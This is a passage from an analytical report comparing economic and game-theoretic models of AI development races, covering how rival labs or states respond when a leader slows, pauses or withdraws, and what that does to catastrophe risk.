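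The same distinction applies when the leader withdraws. With two equal followers and a prize of three stakes, the leader's departure makes the followers slow down if the leader had less than a 60% chance of winning, and speed up if it had more. At Gan's value of κ, a 60% chance corresponds to a head start of about 15 months. This extends the model to leads it doesn't contain, but the result agrees with the lead-gap model, where a leader's departure also does the most damage when its lead is long.

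The condition does not depend on how dangerous AI is, so labs that agree on the prize can disagree about the risk without changing whether rivals speed up or slow down. The ratio of prize to stake is harder to determine. Gan assumes that the prize is half of everything at stake, then chooses κ so that racing labs spend 50% on research, but a different prize with a different κ would fit that target equally well. For three labs, the assumed ratio happens to lie exactly on the dividing line between the two responses, so a small slowdown by one lab has no first-order effect on its rivals.

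### What one lab's slowdown achieves

A large slowdown does have an effect, because it raises each rival's chance of winning well above one third. If one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06%, the share a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if the rule bound all three. The lone lab thus achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would.

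Even this reduction comes mostly from the restrained lab's own slowdown. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would be 61% under Gan's formulas, so their slowing lowers it by only four more points. Rivals respond even less to a milder slowdown. When the restrained lab goes down to 10%, they go down to 46% and the risk is 68%.

The restrained lab finishes about four years after the others, and its chance of winning falls from 33% to about 1%. The payoff formula implies that its expected payoff falls by roughly a fifth while each rival's more than doubles. The lab would also be tempted to speed up again, because at such a slow pace another month of delay lowers the hazard by far less than the 8.3% that a racing lab requires. So the example needs a commitment that the lab can't easily reverse. It also doesn't describe a pause, because labs in this model never change their research share.

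The 75% risk and the 18 months are illustrative figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also tries a full-speed risk of 25%. With that figure, the hurdle for racing labs is 1.7% instead of 8.3%, and the risk under a common rule is 3.8%, so anyone's restraint can achieve less.

### From a slowdown to a withdrawal

A race with one fewer lab is a closer match for a withdrawal. Two racing labs put 11% of their computing power into research, take nearly 28 months and run a 53% risk. Much of the strong calming effect this seems to show, compared with the three-lab race, comes from how Gan counts danger.

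In the main version, each of N labs contributes 1/N of the industry's hazard, so at any given pace two labs are as dangerous as three. Gan assumes this to isolate the effect of competition and warns that it does not estimate how the number of labs changes physical risk. The assumption also means that when one of three labs leaves, each remaining lab becomes responsible for half of the danger instead of a third, so it takes more of the damage from its own speed into account.

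Gan's alternative keeps each lab's contribution to the danger fixed. This seems a better description of a leader that stops building general AI, because its systems no longer add to the danger and its departure does not make other labs' systems more dangerous. The table compares the two versions. The figures on the right are calculated from Gan's alternative formula and calibration, except for the three-lab row, which is the same in both.

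| Labs racing | Research and risk if total danger at a given pace stays the same | Research and risk if each lab's danger stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95%, 81% | about 43%, 83% |
| 3 | 50%, 75% | 50%, 75% |
| 2 | 11%, 53% | about 34%, 55% |
| 1 | 0.06%, 6% | 0.33%, 4% |

Going from three labs to two lowers the risk by about the same amount in both versions, but for different reasons. On the left, the followers become far more careful. On the right, they slow down only from 50% to about 34%. If they had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to 60% because one fewer lab could cause a catastrophe, so their added caution accounts for only about five of the twenty percentage points.

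When one of four labs leaves, the followers' response changes sign. In the version on the right, the remaining three speed up from about 43% to 50%, because a prize of three stakes is below the five-stake threshold. The risk still falls from 83% to 75%. A leader's withdrawal can therefore lower the risk even as its rivals cut more corners, provided that the leader itself was a substantial source of danger. If the leader was much safer than its rivals, its withdrawal would not lower the risk.

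### If narrow products take part of the prize

A leader that withdraws to narrow AI may still sell tools for drug design or engineering, which could meet some of the demand that general AI would otherwise have served. Gan doesn't model this, but one of the paper's variations gives a rough idea of what would follow.

In that variation, the prize falls from three stakes to one, so its share of everything at stake falls from 50% to 25%. The contest remains as sensitive to head starts as before. Three racing labs then choose 8.4% research instead of 50%, and the risk falls from 75% to 48.7%. If a leader's narrow products shrank the prize this much and the leader also left the race, the formulas give a risk of about 35% with either way of counting danger. This is about twenty percentage points lower than if the leader withdrew and the prize stayed the same.

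The inference depends on the products reducing the value of the prize, not the followers' stakes. A follower's stake is the business it would have even if it lost, and specialised tools might well compete with that business. If they halved the stakes and left the prize unchanged, the followers would have less to lose, and their hurdle would rise from 7.5% to 9.2% in the version where each lab's danger stays the same. They would put nearly as much computing power into research as they could, and the risk after the withdrawal would be about 67% instead of 55%. So a leader who wants its products to calm the race would have to offer what customers hope to get from general AI without competing with the followers' current business.

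A smaller prize also changes how the followers respond if the leader slows down without leaving the race. With three labs and a prize of one stake, the ratio is below the threshold of three, so the followers would speed up a little, though from a slower starting pace.

### Slower labs and safer labs

In Gan's model, being careful means going slowly. The model fixes safety research at 5% of each lab's computing power, so labs can't cut it to go faster. They can cut corners only by moving computing power from customers to capability research, which leaves less time to learn about safety before each new level of capability. The results therefore don't show whether a follower would cut its safety research after the leader withdraws.

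Gan examines what happens when something outside the race makes every lab safer. If all three labs have to spend 25% on safety, they raise their research from 50% to 75%, the most they can, and the risk falls to 54%. The paper uses this case to assess the audits in the White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies. If safety research instead becomes 25% more productive, racing labs raise their research to 61%. The risk then falls to 66%, but it would have fallen to 63% if the labs had kept their old pace.

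The second case is relevant to a leader that stops, moves its researchers to safety work and shares the results freely. If the followers behaved like these labs, they would use part of the benefit to go faster but still end up safer than before. Across the range of productivity gains that Gan tries, the extra speed offsets between 26% and 34% of the safety improvement.

### When firms choose between speed and safety

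In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms choose their level of safety directly. Each firm splits scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching general AI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. Whatever a firm doesn't spend on speed goes to safety, so a firm that slows down also becomes safer.

In this model, a firm that convincingly commits to more safety and less speed should lead its competitors to slow down as well, according to an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the paper's authors work. This "sometimes" leaves every firm better off, including the one that made the commitment. The paper likewise finds that commitment devices improve welfare in some environments but not all.

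Gan's labs respond less reliably, and the restrained lab in the calibrated example ends up worse off. This is probably largely because the models treat the hazard from a rival's systems differently. In Gan's payoff, that hazard multiplies everything a lab might get, whether it wins or loses. A safer rival therefore raises the lab's payoff without changing which choice is best, so only the contest for the prize links one lab's pace to another's.

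If the risk of catastrophe depends on how safe the winner's system is, a rival's caution makes losing less bad. Suppose winning is worth 2 to a follower, losing is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth 0. The follower's own system would carry a 30% risk, so a win is worth 1.4 on average. Losing to a rival whose system carries a 50% risk is worth 0.5, while losing to one with a 10% risk is worth 0.9. The careful rival therefore cuts the follower's gain from winning from 0.9 to 0.5, which weakens the reason to hurry. This example is not from the paper, but Wioletta Dziuda, one of its authors, describes the same logic in reverse. Firms may race even when they expect general AI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, and they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

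By this logic, slowing down and withdrawing could have opposite effects. A careful leader reassures its followers only if it might still win. Once it leaves, each follower faces the prospect of losing to another follower, who may be less careful. This reading fits the model's result that a government project putting safety before speed would encourage private competitors to be more cautious. That is an argument for a careful developer to stay in the race, even if it moves slowly.

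The earlier finding that a race is safer with fewer firms favours a leader's withdrawal, as long as its resources stay in the race. The model also has a critical number of firms. Below that number, firms expect to gain from achieving general AI, and giving each of them more resources makes the race safer. Above it, firms race even though they expect general AI to have negative value, and more resources make the race more dangerous. If a leader left and its chips and staff went to its competitors, the effect would therefore depend on how many competitors remained. Leaving two or three well-funded firms might be safer than leaving many, but the critical number depends on the circumstances of the race.

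### When the boldest developer sets the risk

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reached a different result about the number of competitors. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper. In the 2025 model, each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and improve the developer's chance of winning, but beyond some unknown point they trigger a catastrophe for everyone. The loosest restrictions anyone chooses therefore determine the risk.

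In Polborn's model, a developer with stricter restrictions than its least cautious rival lowers its own chance of winning without preventing any harm. In equilibrium, all developers therefore choose the same restrictions, and the one that values winning most determines how loose these can be. Anthropic fears that developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if a careful developer paused, but in the model they set it even while the careful developer is still racing.

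Risk is highest with two competitors, as long as no developer values winning more than avoiding catastrophe. With more competitors, a small increase in power is less likely to decide who wins, while a catastrophe remains just as bad for each of them. In one of Polborn's examples, winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe and depends heavily on power. His formula gives a risk of 35% for four developers, 39% for three and 42% for two, while a lone developer would take no risk.

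When the leader withdraws from a three-way race between equals, the remaining developers become slightly more reckless. If the developers are not equals, the effect depends more on who leaves. In a race where power matters less, and two developers value victory at 0.1 and a third values it at 0.3, Polborn's formula gives a risk of 15%. The risk drops to 7% if the third developer leaves, but rises to 16% if one of the others does. A leader that stops out of concern for safety is unlikely to be the developer that values victory most, so in this model its withdrawal probably won't make the others more careful.

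Polborn and Gan disagree about two-lab races partly because they calculate danger differently. Gan adds up the hazards from all labs, so a lab that slows down always removes some danger. Polborn counts only the hazard from the boldest lab. This fits a threat such as a dangerous capability that some lab will stumble on first, but it fits less well if each lab has its own independent chance of losing control of a system.

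### When a trailing state joins a moratorium

The two-state game by Roussel and colleagues also gives an exact condition under which the trailing state matches the leader's moratorium, the paper's term for full precautions.

Four quantities determine the follower's response. Δ is the leader's lead in capability, and σ measures uncertainty about the technology, which makes the lead count for less. W is the advantage of winning over losing safely, up to 1 for a winner-takes-all race. C is the harm from a catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of a safe win. If s is the level of safety while racing, here 0.85, the follower answers a restrained leader with restraint of its own when

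C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × P − 1,

where P is the leader's chance of winning if both hold back. The table gives the lowest C that satisfies the condition.

| Lead Δ | Advantage of winning W | Uncertainty σ | Follower holds back if C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The further behind a follower is, the harder it is to persuade it to hold back. Against a restrained leader, a follower that holds back has about 60% of the chance of winning it would have by racing if the two states are level, but only about a third if it is 0.2 behind. Distant followers are also the ones likely to speed up in Gan's model, whereas in this model they just keep racing.

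The formulas also show why the threshold at a lead of 0.2 is much higher, about 16, when the leader races. If the follower holds back against a restrained leader, it gives up two thirds of its chance of winning but removes the remaining 5.7% risk of catastrophe. Holding back against a racing leader cuts its chance of winning from 12% to 3% and barely changes the risk, because the leader will probably win and create the danger anyway. As in the example of the careful rival, restraint is worthwhile only if the other side's victory would be safe.

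If the leader left the race permanently, the lone follower would choose full precautions at any level of C, as in a two-team race in the lead-gap model.

The follower is easier to persuade when the advantage from winning (W) is smaller or uncertainty (σ) is greater. A pledge to share the benefits of AI, like the windfall clause, would reduce W if the follower believed it. An announcement that convinced the follower that general AI is within reach could lower σ, which at a lead of 0.2 would raise the threshold from 1.6 to 3.6.

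As in Grace's game, the follower's own estimate of the danger is the one that matters. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public are taking the danger more seriously, citing open letters by researchers, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, and a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. Much of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain. If the United States leads and China follows, American polls are weak evidence of the estimate that matters, which is Beijing's.

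## Dynamic races: what followers do after the leader stops

In a dynamic race model, developers watch each other's progress and revise their choices as the race goes on, so a leader can pause and resume, and a follower can give up or come back. Economists first built such models for patent races, in which the first firm to make a discovery takes all or most of the reward.

### Followers who had given up

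Even a tiny lead can make the follower drop out of a patent race at the start. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows this for two firms whose chance of discovery grows with their research experience. In its example, the research would be profitable for one firm but not for two. If both stay in, the leader is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable whatever its rival does. After that the leader will never quit, so the follower can only lose money by staying. A follower that foresees this quits at once, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

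The follower has more reason to stay in the race if it can jump ahead, which economists call leapfrogging. When research has two stages, a follower may finish the first stage before the leader by luck. It may also catch up unnoticed if firms learn about each other's work with a delay. In these versions, firms compete hard while they are nearly level, and one drops out if the other pulls far ahead.

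A leader who stops removes the follower's reason for dropping out. Suppose a patent is worth 100, each stage of research succeeds at a rate of 10% a year, and firms discount the future at 5% a year. Research costs 4.5 a year in the first stage and 2 a year in the second. By Fudenberg and colleagues' formulas, reaching the second stage is worth 32 to the follower if the leader is already there, but 53 if the leader has left the race. A year of first-stage research is therefore worth 3.2 with the leader present and 5.3 without it. Since that research costs 4.5, the follower quits if the leader is present and continues if the leader has left. Their model doesn't allow a firm that has quit to return, so it is an inference that such a follower would resume research once the leader stops. The same reasoning applies to a newcomer that had stayed out because of the leader.

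*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race in which firms can vary their effort. In its main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap shrinks. A pause that lets the follower draw closer should therefore intensify the race once the leader resumes. A laboratory study with the same main title found only limited support for the theory.

Firms in the two patent-race models do not choose how safe to be, and none is harmed by another's accidents. The models therefore give a reason to expect followers to become more active after the leader stops, but no reason to expect them to become more careless.

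### Catching up, then holding back

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds a shared danger. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than a racing firm's speed of 1.

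The danger depends only on the frontier, meaning the higher of the two capabilities. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this hazard never falls as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A follower therefore adds no danger until it passes the leader. If the leader pauses above the threshold, its existing systems remain risky until safety catches up.

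Each firm earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB),

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The number α measures how quickly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how quickly its rival's progress lowers it. Firms discount future profits at a rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, the follower goes at full speed only until it catches up with the leader. The leader knows this and chooses when to let it catch up, sometimes after racing ahead a little longer. Once the firms are level, they race up to the threshold if they are below it and then move with it at speed g. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until the threshold reaches them. If they are too far above it, they race on, because they would lose too much by waiting.

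Which pattern is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard under which a race starting from the threshold would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard. The table gives the two cutoffs and their values for α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
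| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

When both firms race instead of pacing, each goes faster by 1 − g. Each firm's profits then grow faster by only (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's progress reduces them. If the hazard is lower than this gain, both firms prefer racing to mutual restraint. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, because its profits grow more slowly by (1 − g)α. If its rival will never slow down, the firm benefits from slowing down only when the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

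Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, r is 3 and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader is on the safety threshold and 0.1 ahead of the follower. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's payoff, per unit of its initial profit, depends on what happens next.

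| What the firms do | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|
| Both race from the start | 0.3448 |
| Leader slows until the follower is level, then both race | 0.3396 |
| Leader slows until the follower is level, then both pace | 0.370 |

The last figure follows from the paper's formulas. The leader gains by slowing down only if it expects the follower to hold back after catching up. It can't learn this by watching the follower, which goes at full speed until it catches up whether or not it will then hold back. Someone who saw the follower going at full speed after the leader slowed down might therefore conclude that restraint had failed, even if the follower would hold back once it caught up.

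This result applies to a slowdown that the leader can reverse. It also takes the speed of safety progress as given, although a restrained leader could increase it by moving researchers to safety work. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.9, for example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

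### Hidden progress

AI companies have internal models that the public can't yet see. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh assume that new capability becomes visible, and starts to bring profit and risk, only after a deployment lag. A firm that promised to pace could then race in secret and build a lead before its rival noticed.

Pacing fails at any lag if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag if it is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough, provided the hazard itself never reaches the upper cutoff. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other values from the example, the longest lag that works is about 0.61 units of time, during which a cheating firm could build a lead of about 0.3. A race at that hazard lasts 1.1 units of time on average before a disaster.

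Racing by both firms remains a possible equilibrium at every lag, so openness makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside them. Rivals would also have trouble verifying a leader's announced stop, because from outside, a company that has stopped looks much like one that hasn't released anything lately.

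### If the leader can never resume

One way firms can sustain pacing is for each to threaten to race forever if the other breaks the pace. A leader that has permanently withdrawn can't make that threat, so the follower decides alone how far to go.

Fudenberg and Koh don't analyse this case, but their formulas can be applied to it. A lone follower keeps the whole gain from going faster because no rival's progress reduces it. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the follower therefore stays at the threshold only when the hazard exceeds the upper cutoff. At a hazard of 0.9, two firms could have paced together, but a lone follower would race on because racing is worth 0.53 to it and pacing 0.50. A withdrawal can therefore end restraint that two firms might have maintained. If both firms would have raced anyway, the withdrawal only delays the danger until the follower reaches the threshold.

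The answer changes if the hazard keeps rising with distance, as in Fudenberg and Koh's own example. Racing is then worth only 0.47 to a lone follower, so the follower stays at the threshold. Because its profits would grow quickly, it has more to lose from the high hazards late in a race.

The calculation doesn't account for a third firm taking the leader's place, or for the follower doing less safety research than the leader did, which would slow the threshold's rise. The model also treats existing capability as permanent, but a leader that shut down its general systems and kept only narrow ones would immediately remove some danger if the general systems had been above the threshold.

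In an earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms start level and advance at the same speed until each stops for good. The danger comes from developing the technology, as if a disaster strikes when the frontier crosses some unknown level. A follower that only repeats what the leader has already done therefore adds no risk, and there is no further risk once both firms have stopped.

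After one firm stops, the other continues until the proportional increase in its profit from the next step would be smaller than the added risk of losing everything. In one example, the firms divide a market according to their capabilities, and the hazard rises exponentially from 0.2. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows how far the second firm goes. Capability is measured in units of time spent at full speed.

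| First firm stops at | Second firm stops at | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.23 | 27% |
| 1 | 1.80 | 41% |
| 2 | 2.35 | 54% |
| 2.75 | 2.75 | 63% |

The earlier the first firm stops for good, the earlier the second one does. If the first stops before 2.75, the second always goes further, but once it is well ahead it has most of the market and gains little from another step. In this model, a permanent stop makes the rival more restrained only in the sense that it stops sooner, because neither firm can choose to be more careful at a given level of capability.

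Stopping at 1 lowers the first firm's profit. With these values, its profit is highest if it waits until 2.75, so in equilibrium both firms stop there and the risk is 63%. A leader would stop at 1 only if it cared about more than its own profit. What it can achieve is also limited, because the second firm always goes at least as far as a monopolist would.

How much an early stop achieves depends on the market. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where AI lowers firms' production costs, a firm whose rival never started would stop at 0.51, while two competing firms would go no further than 0.59. The leader's early stop hardly matters in this case because rivalry adds little to how far the firms go.

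Rivals also have to learn of the stop. If the news travels too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster news rules this out, but each firm is then tempted to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. In the version of the model that Fudenberg and Koh use to study trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster if firms learn of stops with a delay and think it likely enough that the rival would never stop. A visible and irreversible withdrawal has an advantage over a pause because it would settle the follower's doubts about whether the leader has stopped and whether it ever would.

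### Trailing states that gamble

A follower in these models is dangerous only after it takes the lead, but in the model of Stafford and colleagues, a state can cause a disaster while it is still behind by deploying a technology it doesn't yet understand.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and has some chance of moving up each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. In one of the paper's examples, a version at the limit of a state's knowledge has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, compared with 1% for a version one step below. At level 3 the technology is safe. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces a state's utility by e, its enmity towards the winner.

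A state at level 1 has to accept the 11% risk to compete. Catching up gives it a safer way to try to win, because at level 2 it can deploy something equally powerful at a risk of 1%.

Whether a state gambles before then depends on its enmity and on how well its technology works. Suppose one attempt gives it a 39% chance of winning, an 11% chance of disaster and a 50% chance that nothing happens. If it would surely lose without trying, its expected harm is its enmity, e, on a scale where disaster counts as 1. Trying once changes this to 0.11 + 0.5e, which is lower than e only if e is above 0.22, so a less hostile state waits. If its technology almost never works, even a hostile state has little reason to try.

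The most dangerous follower is close enough to win by cutting corners but too far behind to win safely. The risk falls if this follower catches up, or if the gap widens until it has no real chance of winning. If a milder or weaker follower catches up, the risk rises. Stafford and colleagues suggest that other countries might help a reckless laggard catch up or help the leader pull away, although they think reducing enmity may work better.

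A pause by the leader closes the gap, so its effect depends on the kind of follower. Withdrawal from a two-state race has a larger effect, because the follower has nobody left to beat and the model doesn't penalize delay, so it can wait until the technology is safe. With three states, the outcome may be worse. If two hostile states share the lead and one withdraws, the other has a single laggard behind it, and that arrangement encourages gambling. Stafford and colleagues find that two leaders and one laggard can be the safest arrangement when enmity and the laggard's technology are both in a middle range.

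Their results also complicate the idea that a leader should stop and give away its safety research, because that research can lead states to deploy when they would otherwise wait. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, a trailing state deploys its most powerful version only if the risk of disaster is below about 17%, and the leader does so only if the risk is below 20%. Safety research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both to deploy. When enmity is high and states are already deploying their most powerful versions, the same research just makes those versions safer.

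### When the follower drops out

A laggard can also leave the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model two states that decide in each period whether to do AI research. Research may produce a discovery, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states. The first state to pass an unknown threshold gets transformative AI and a large advantage. The model doesn't include spending on safety, so the danger depends on how many states do research and for how long.

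A state that falls too far behind gives up for good if ordinary AI advances are worth little. If they are worth a lot, it keeps going however far behind it is, because the research is worthwhile even without a realistic chance of winning the final prize.

The paper doesn't consider a leader's withdrawal, but the effect would depend on whether the laggard was still doing research. If it was, only one state would remain to cause accidents. If the laggard had already given up, the leader's departure could bring it back. The number of active states would stay at one, but the returning state would have to repeat the leader's discoveries before making new ones, with a chance of an accident each time. The leader's withdrawal would then delay transformative AI and might add accidents.

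Stafford and Trager focus more on a deal in which the laggard does no research, while the leader keeps working towards transformative AI and shares some of its older discoveries. They compare this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers share civilian technology with countries that give up nuclear weapons. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard can start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. Paying the laggard to stay out can fail where sharing works, because without the shared discoveries the laggard falls further behind, until the leader no longer needs to pay.

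When the stakes are high, the deal works only if the gap is the right size. In one example, the leader must be exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race, and with a gap of three, the leader sees too little threat to keep sharing. A leader three discoveries ahead could make a deal possible by pausing until the gap is two, but a longer pause would ruin it. The laggard still gains from the pause in this case, even though the leader ends up going on alone.

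### The value of waiting

When a decision is irreversible and its results are uncertain, waiting to learn more has value. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of being beaten destroys this value in a race for general AI.

Two states can deploy general AI at any time. The chance π that it is safe grows as they spend more time on safety research. In the winner-takes-all version, the state that deploys first pays a cost I and gains V if the system is safe. If it is unsafe, both states lose D. The expected payoffs are

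first state: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second state: −(1 − π)D.

The loss from a disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares coming first with coming second. Coming first is better whenever πV is larger than I, however large the loss. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for cases in which a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

Suppose V is 6, I is 1 and D is 10. Two rivals will then deploy as soon as the chance of safety reaches 17%. A state without a rival compares deploying with not deploying, and it won't deploy until the chance is at least 69%. If D rises to 100, the lone state waits until the chance is at least 95%, while the rivals still deploy at 17%.

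This result assumes that if one state waits, the other immediately deploys an equally unsafe system. Tan doubts that voluntary pause agreements would work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. Yet in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can restrain each other with unchanged payoffs if the hazard is high enough and they can see each other's progress soon enough. The risk of a shared disaster does not affect the choice of a state that expects its rival to deploy anyway, but it does matter to a state that believes its rival would also wait, because then waiting means that nobody deploys yet.

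A rival's withdrawal can restore the value of waiting. Tan doesn't model withdrawal, but describes a close equivalent, in which reliable monitoring shows that a rival will be unable to deploy for a long time. The other state then has a temporary monopoly and can weigh the full risk again. In the example, if the only rival verifiably and permanently withdrew, the chance of safety the other state requires before deploying would rise from 17% to at least 69%.

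A pause gives the follower less time than a permanent stop, because the follower benefits from waiting only until the leader could restart and deploy. A leader that has kept its staff and chips may be able to do so quickly. Tan expects states to sprint near the end of the race even under perfect monitoring, because a state that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first.

Even the leader's permanent withdrawal has little effect if another competitor remains. Tan notes that the disaster term also cancels out with more than two players. In the example, if a third state is as capable as the follower, both still deploy at 17%.

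As in the example of the careful rival, the follower may hurry even more if it trusts the remaining rival less than it trusted the leader. If the follower thinks it and the rival each have a 50% chance of safety, it deploys once V reaches 2. If it gives the rival only a 40% chance, it deploys even when V is close to zero, because it believes that doing so is safer.

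## When followers depend on the leader's discoveries

In most of the race models so far, a follower advances only through its own work. Real followers also read the leader's papers, hire its staff, train on its AI models' answers and sometimes steal its secrets. Diffusion is the progress a follower makes from the leader's discoveries instead of its own research.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds diffusion to the takeoff model behind the contest results. The leading state starts six months ahead of the other and can race, slow down or pause. In the simulations, the follower always goes at full speed, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model it does so only until it catches up.

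### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

In the simplest version, the follower's capability grows each month by

a + δG,

where a is the follower's own research, G is the gap to the leader, and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at this speed. The sum G + a/δ then falls at the constant proportional rate δ, so a gap that starts at G₀ becomes, after t months,

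G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.

The follower catches up when the gap reaches zero. Solving for t gives the catch-up time:

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + u), where u = δG₀/a.

The number u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts.

Suppose the leader gains one unit of capability a month and is six units ahead. The follower keeps pace by adding 0.2 units a month through its own research and 0.8 through diffusion, so δ is 0.133 and u is 4. The raw lead is six months, because the leader was at the follower's level six months ago. But if the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. It closes 4.1 units of the gap in the first six months and the remaining 1.9 in the next six, because it has less left to copy as the gap shrinks. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months.

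These round numbers are close to Gan's calibration, which takes its targets from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). The group estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. Gan uses a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. In the full model, computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up research. To fit both targets, diffusion has to close 10.6% of the gap each month and supply 81% of the follower's initial progress.

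### How slowly the leader can go

A leader that slows down instead of halting still makes discoveries for the follower to copy, but it also keeps advancing. If it advances at a constant speed v, the gap changes by v − a − δG each month. When the gap is nearly closed, diffusion almost stops, and only the two states' own speeds matter. The follower therefore never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research (v ≥ a), but it does overtake a slower one unless that leader reaches the final milestone first. In the example, the leader could slow from 1 unit a month to 0.2 without losing its lead.

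In the calibrated model, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed when both are at the same capability. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the leader can stay ahead by using 0.86% of its computing power for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. If it uses only 0.5%, it loses the lead after about 20 months. The common rule in Gan's contest model would set the share for domestic labs at 0.06%, and a foreign follower would then overtake the leader in less than 14 months.

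A leader near the threshold stays ahead, but by the time it finishes, after almost four years, the follower has nearly caught up, and the leader could not halt again without losing first place.

### What a pause does to the risk

The risk of catastrophe in Gan's model is 80% if both states race. It falls to 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months at the start and moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety research, and to 27% if both states pause for 12 months.

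The follower's restraint adds so little because most of the danger comes from the leader, whose systems account for 67 of the 80 percentage points of catastrophe risk in the race. The pause gives the leader time to learn about safety before it builds its most dangerous systems. The leader then resumes with four times as much computing power and pulls away from the follower again. A mutual pause helps mainly because it can last longer. With a 24-month mutual pause, the risk is 7%, whereas a leader that paused alone for that long would lose its lead halfway through.

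These figures all assume that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one state reaches the final milestone, for example because the winner uses its AI to make the other state's systems safe. Gan calls this a substantive assumption and also reports results without it. If each state remains dangerous until it finishes its own development, the risk is 99% in a race, 94% if the leader pauses for 12 months, and still 79% if both states pause for 24 months. The large benefit of a unilateral pause therefore depends on the leader winning afterwards and being able to stop the follower's accidents.

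The effect of a pause also depends on the length of the takeoff. If the takeoff takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, a pause by the leader alone lowers the risk from 87% to 49% at best, when it starts after almost 15 months.

Reducing diffusion makes a pause more effective. For instance, if the leader halved diffusion through better security, it could pause for about 15 months, and the risk would fall to 18%. American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by states, so the AI Futures Project thinks that slowing capability work while improving security might even lengthen the US lead at the level where it matters most.

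### Rules that make the leader safer and the world less safe

Some forms of restraint lower the risk from the leader's own systems but raise the total risk. One is a ceiling on monthly risk, which makes the leader slow down whenever its systems become too dangerous. Another is a rule that only older models may help with AI research. Without a follower, the ceiling lowers the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, and the rule lowers it to 68%. With a follower racing, the ceiling raises the total risk from 80% to 97%, and the rule raises it to 87%.

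The table shows these and other rules. The middle columns divide the total by whose systems cause the catastrophe, and the last column is calculated without assuming that the first arrival ends all danger. Some parts don't add up exactly to the total because of rounding.

| Leader's choice | Total risk | From leader | From follower | Total if both must finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
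| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Only older models for research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| 12-month pause, computing power to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| 25% of computing power to safety, research unchanged | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
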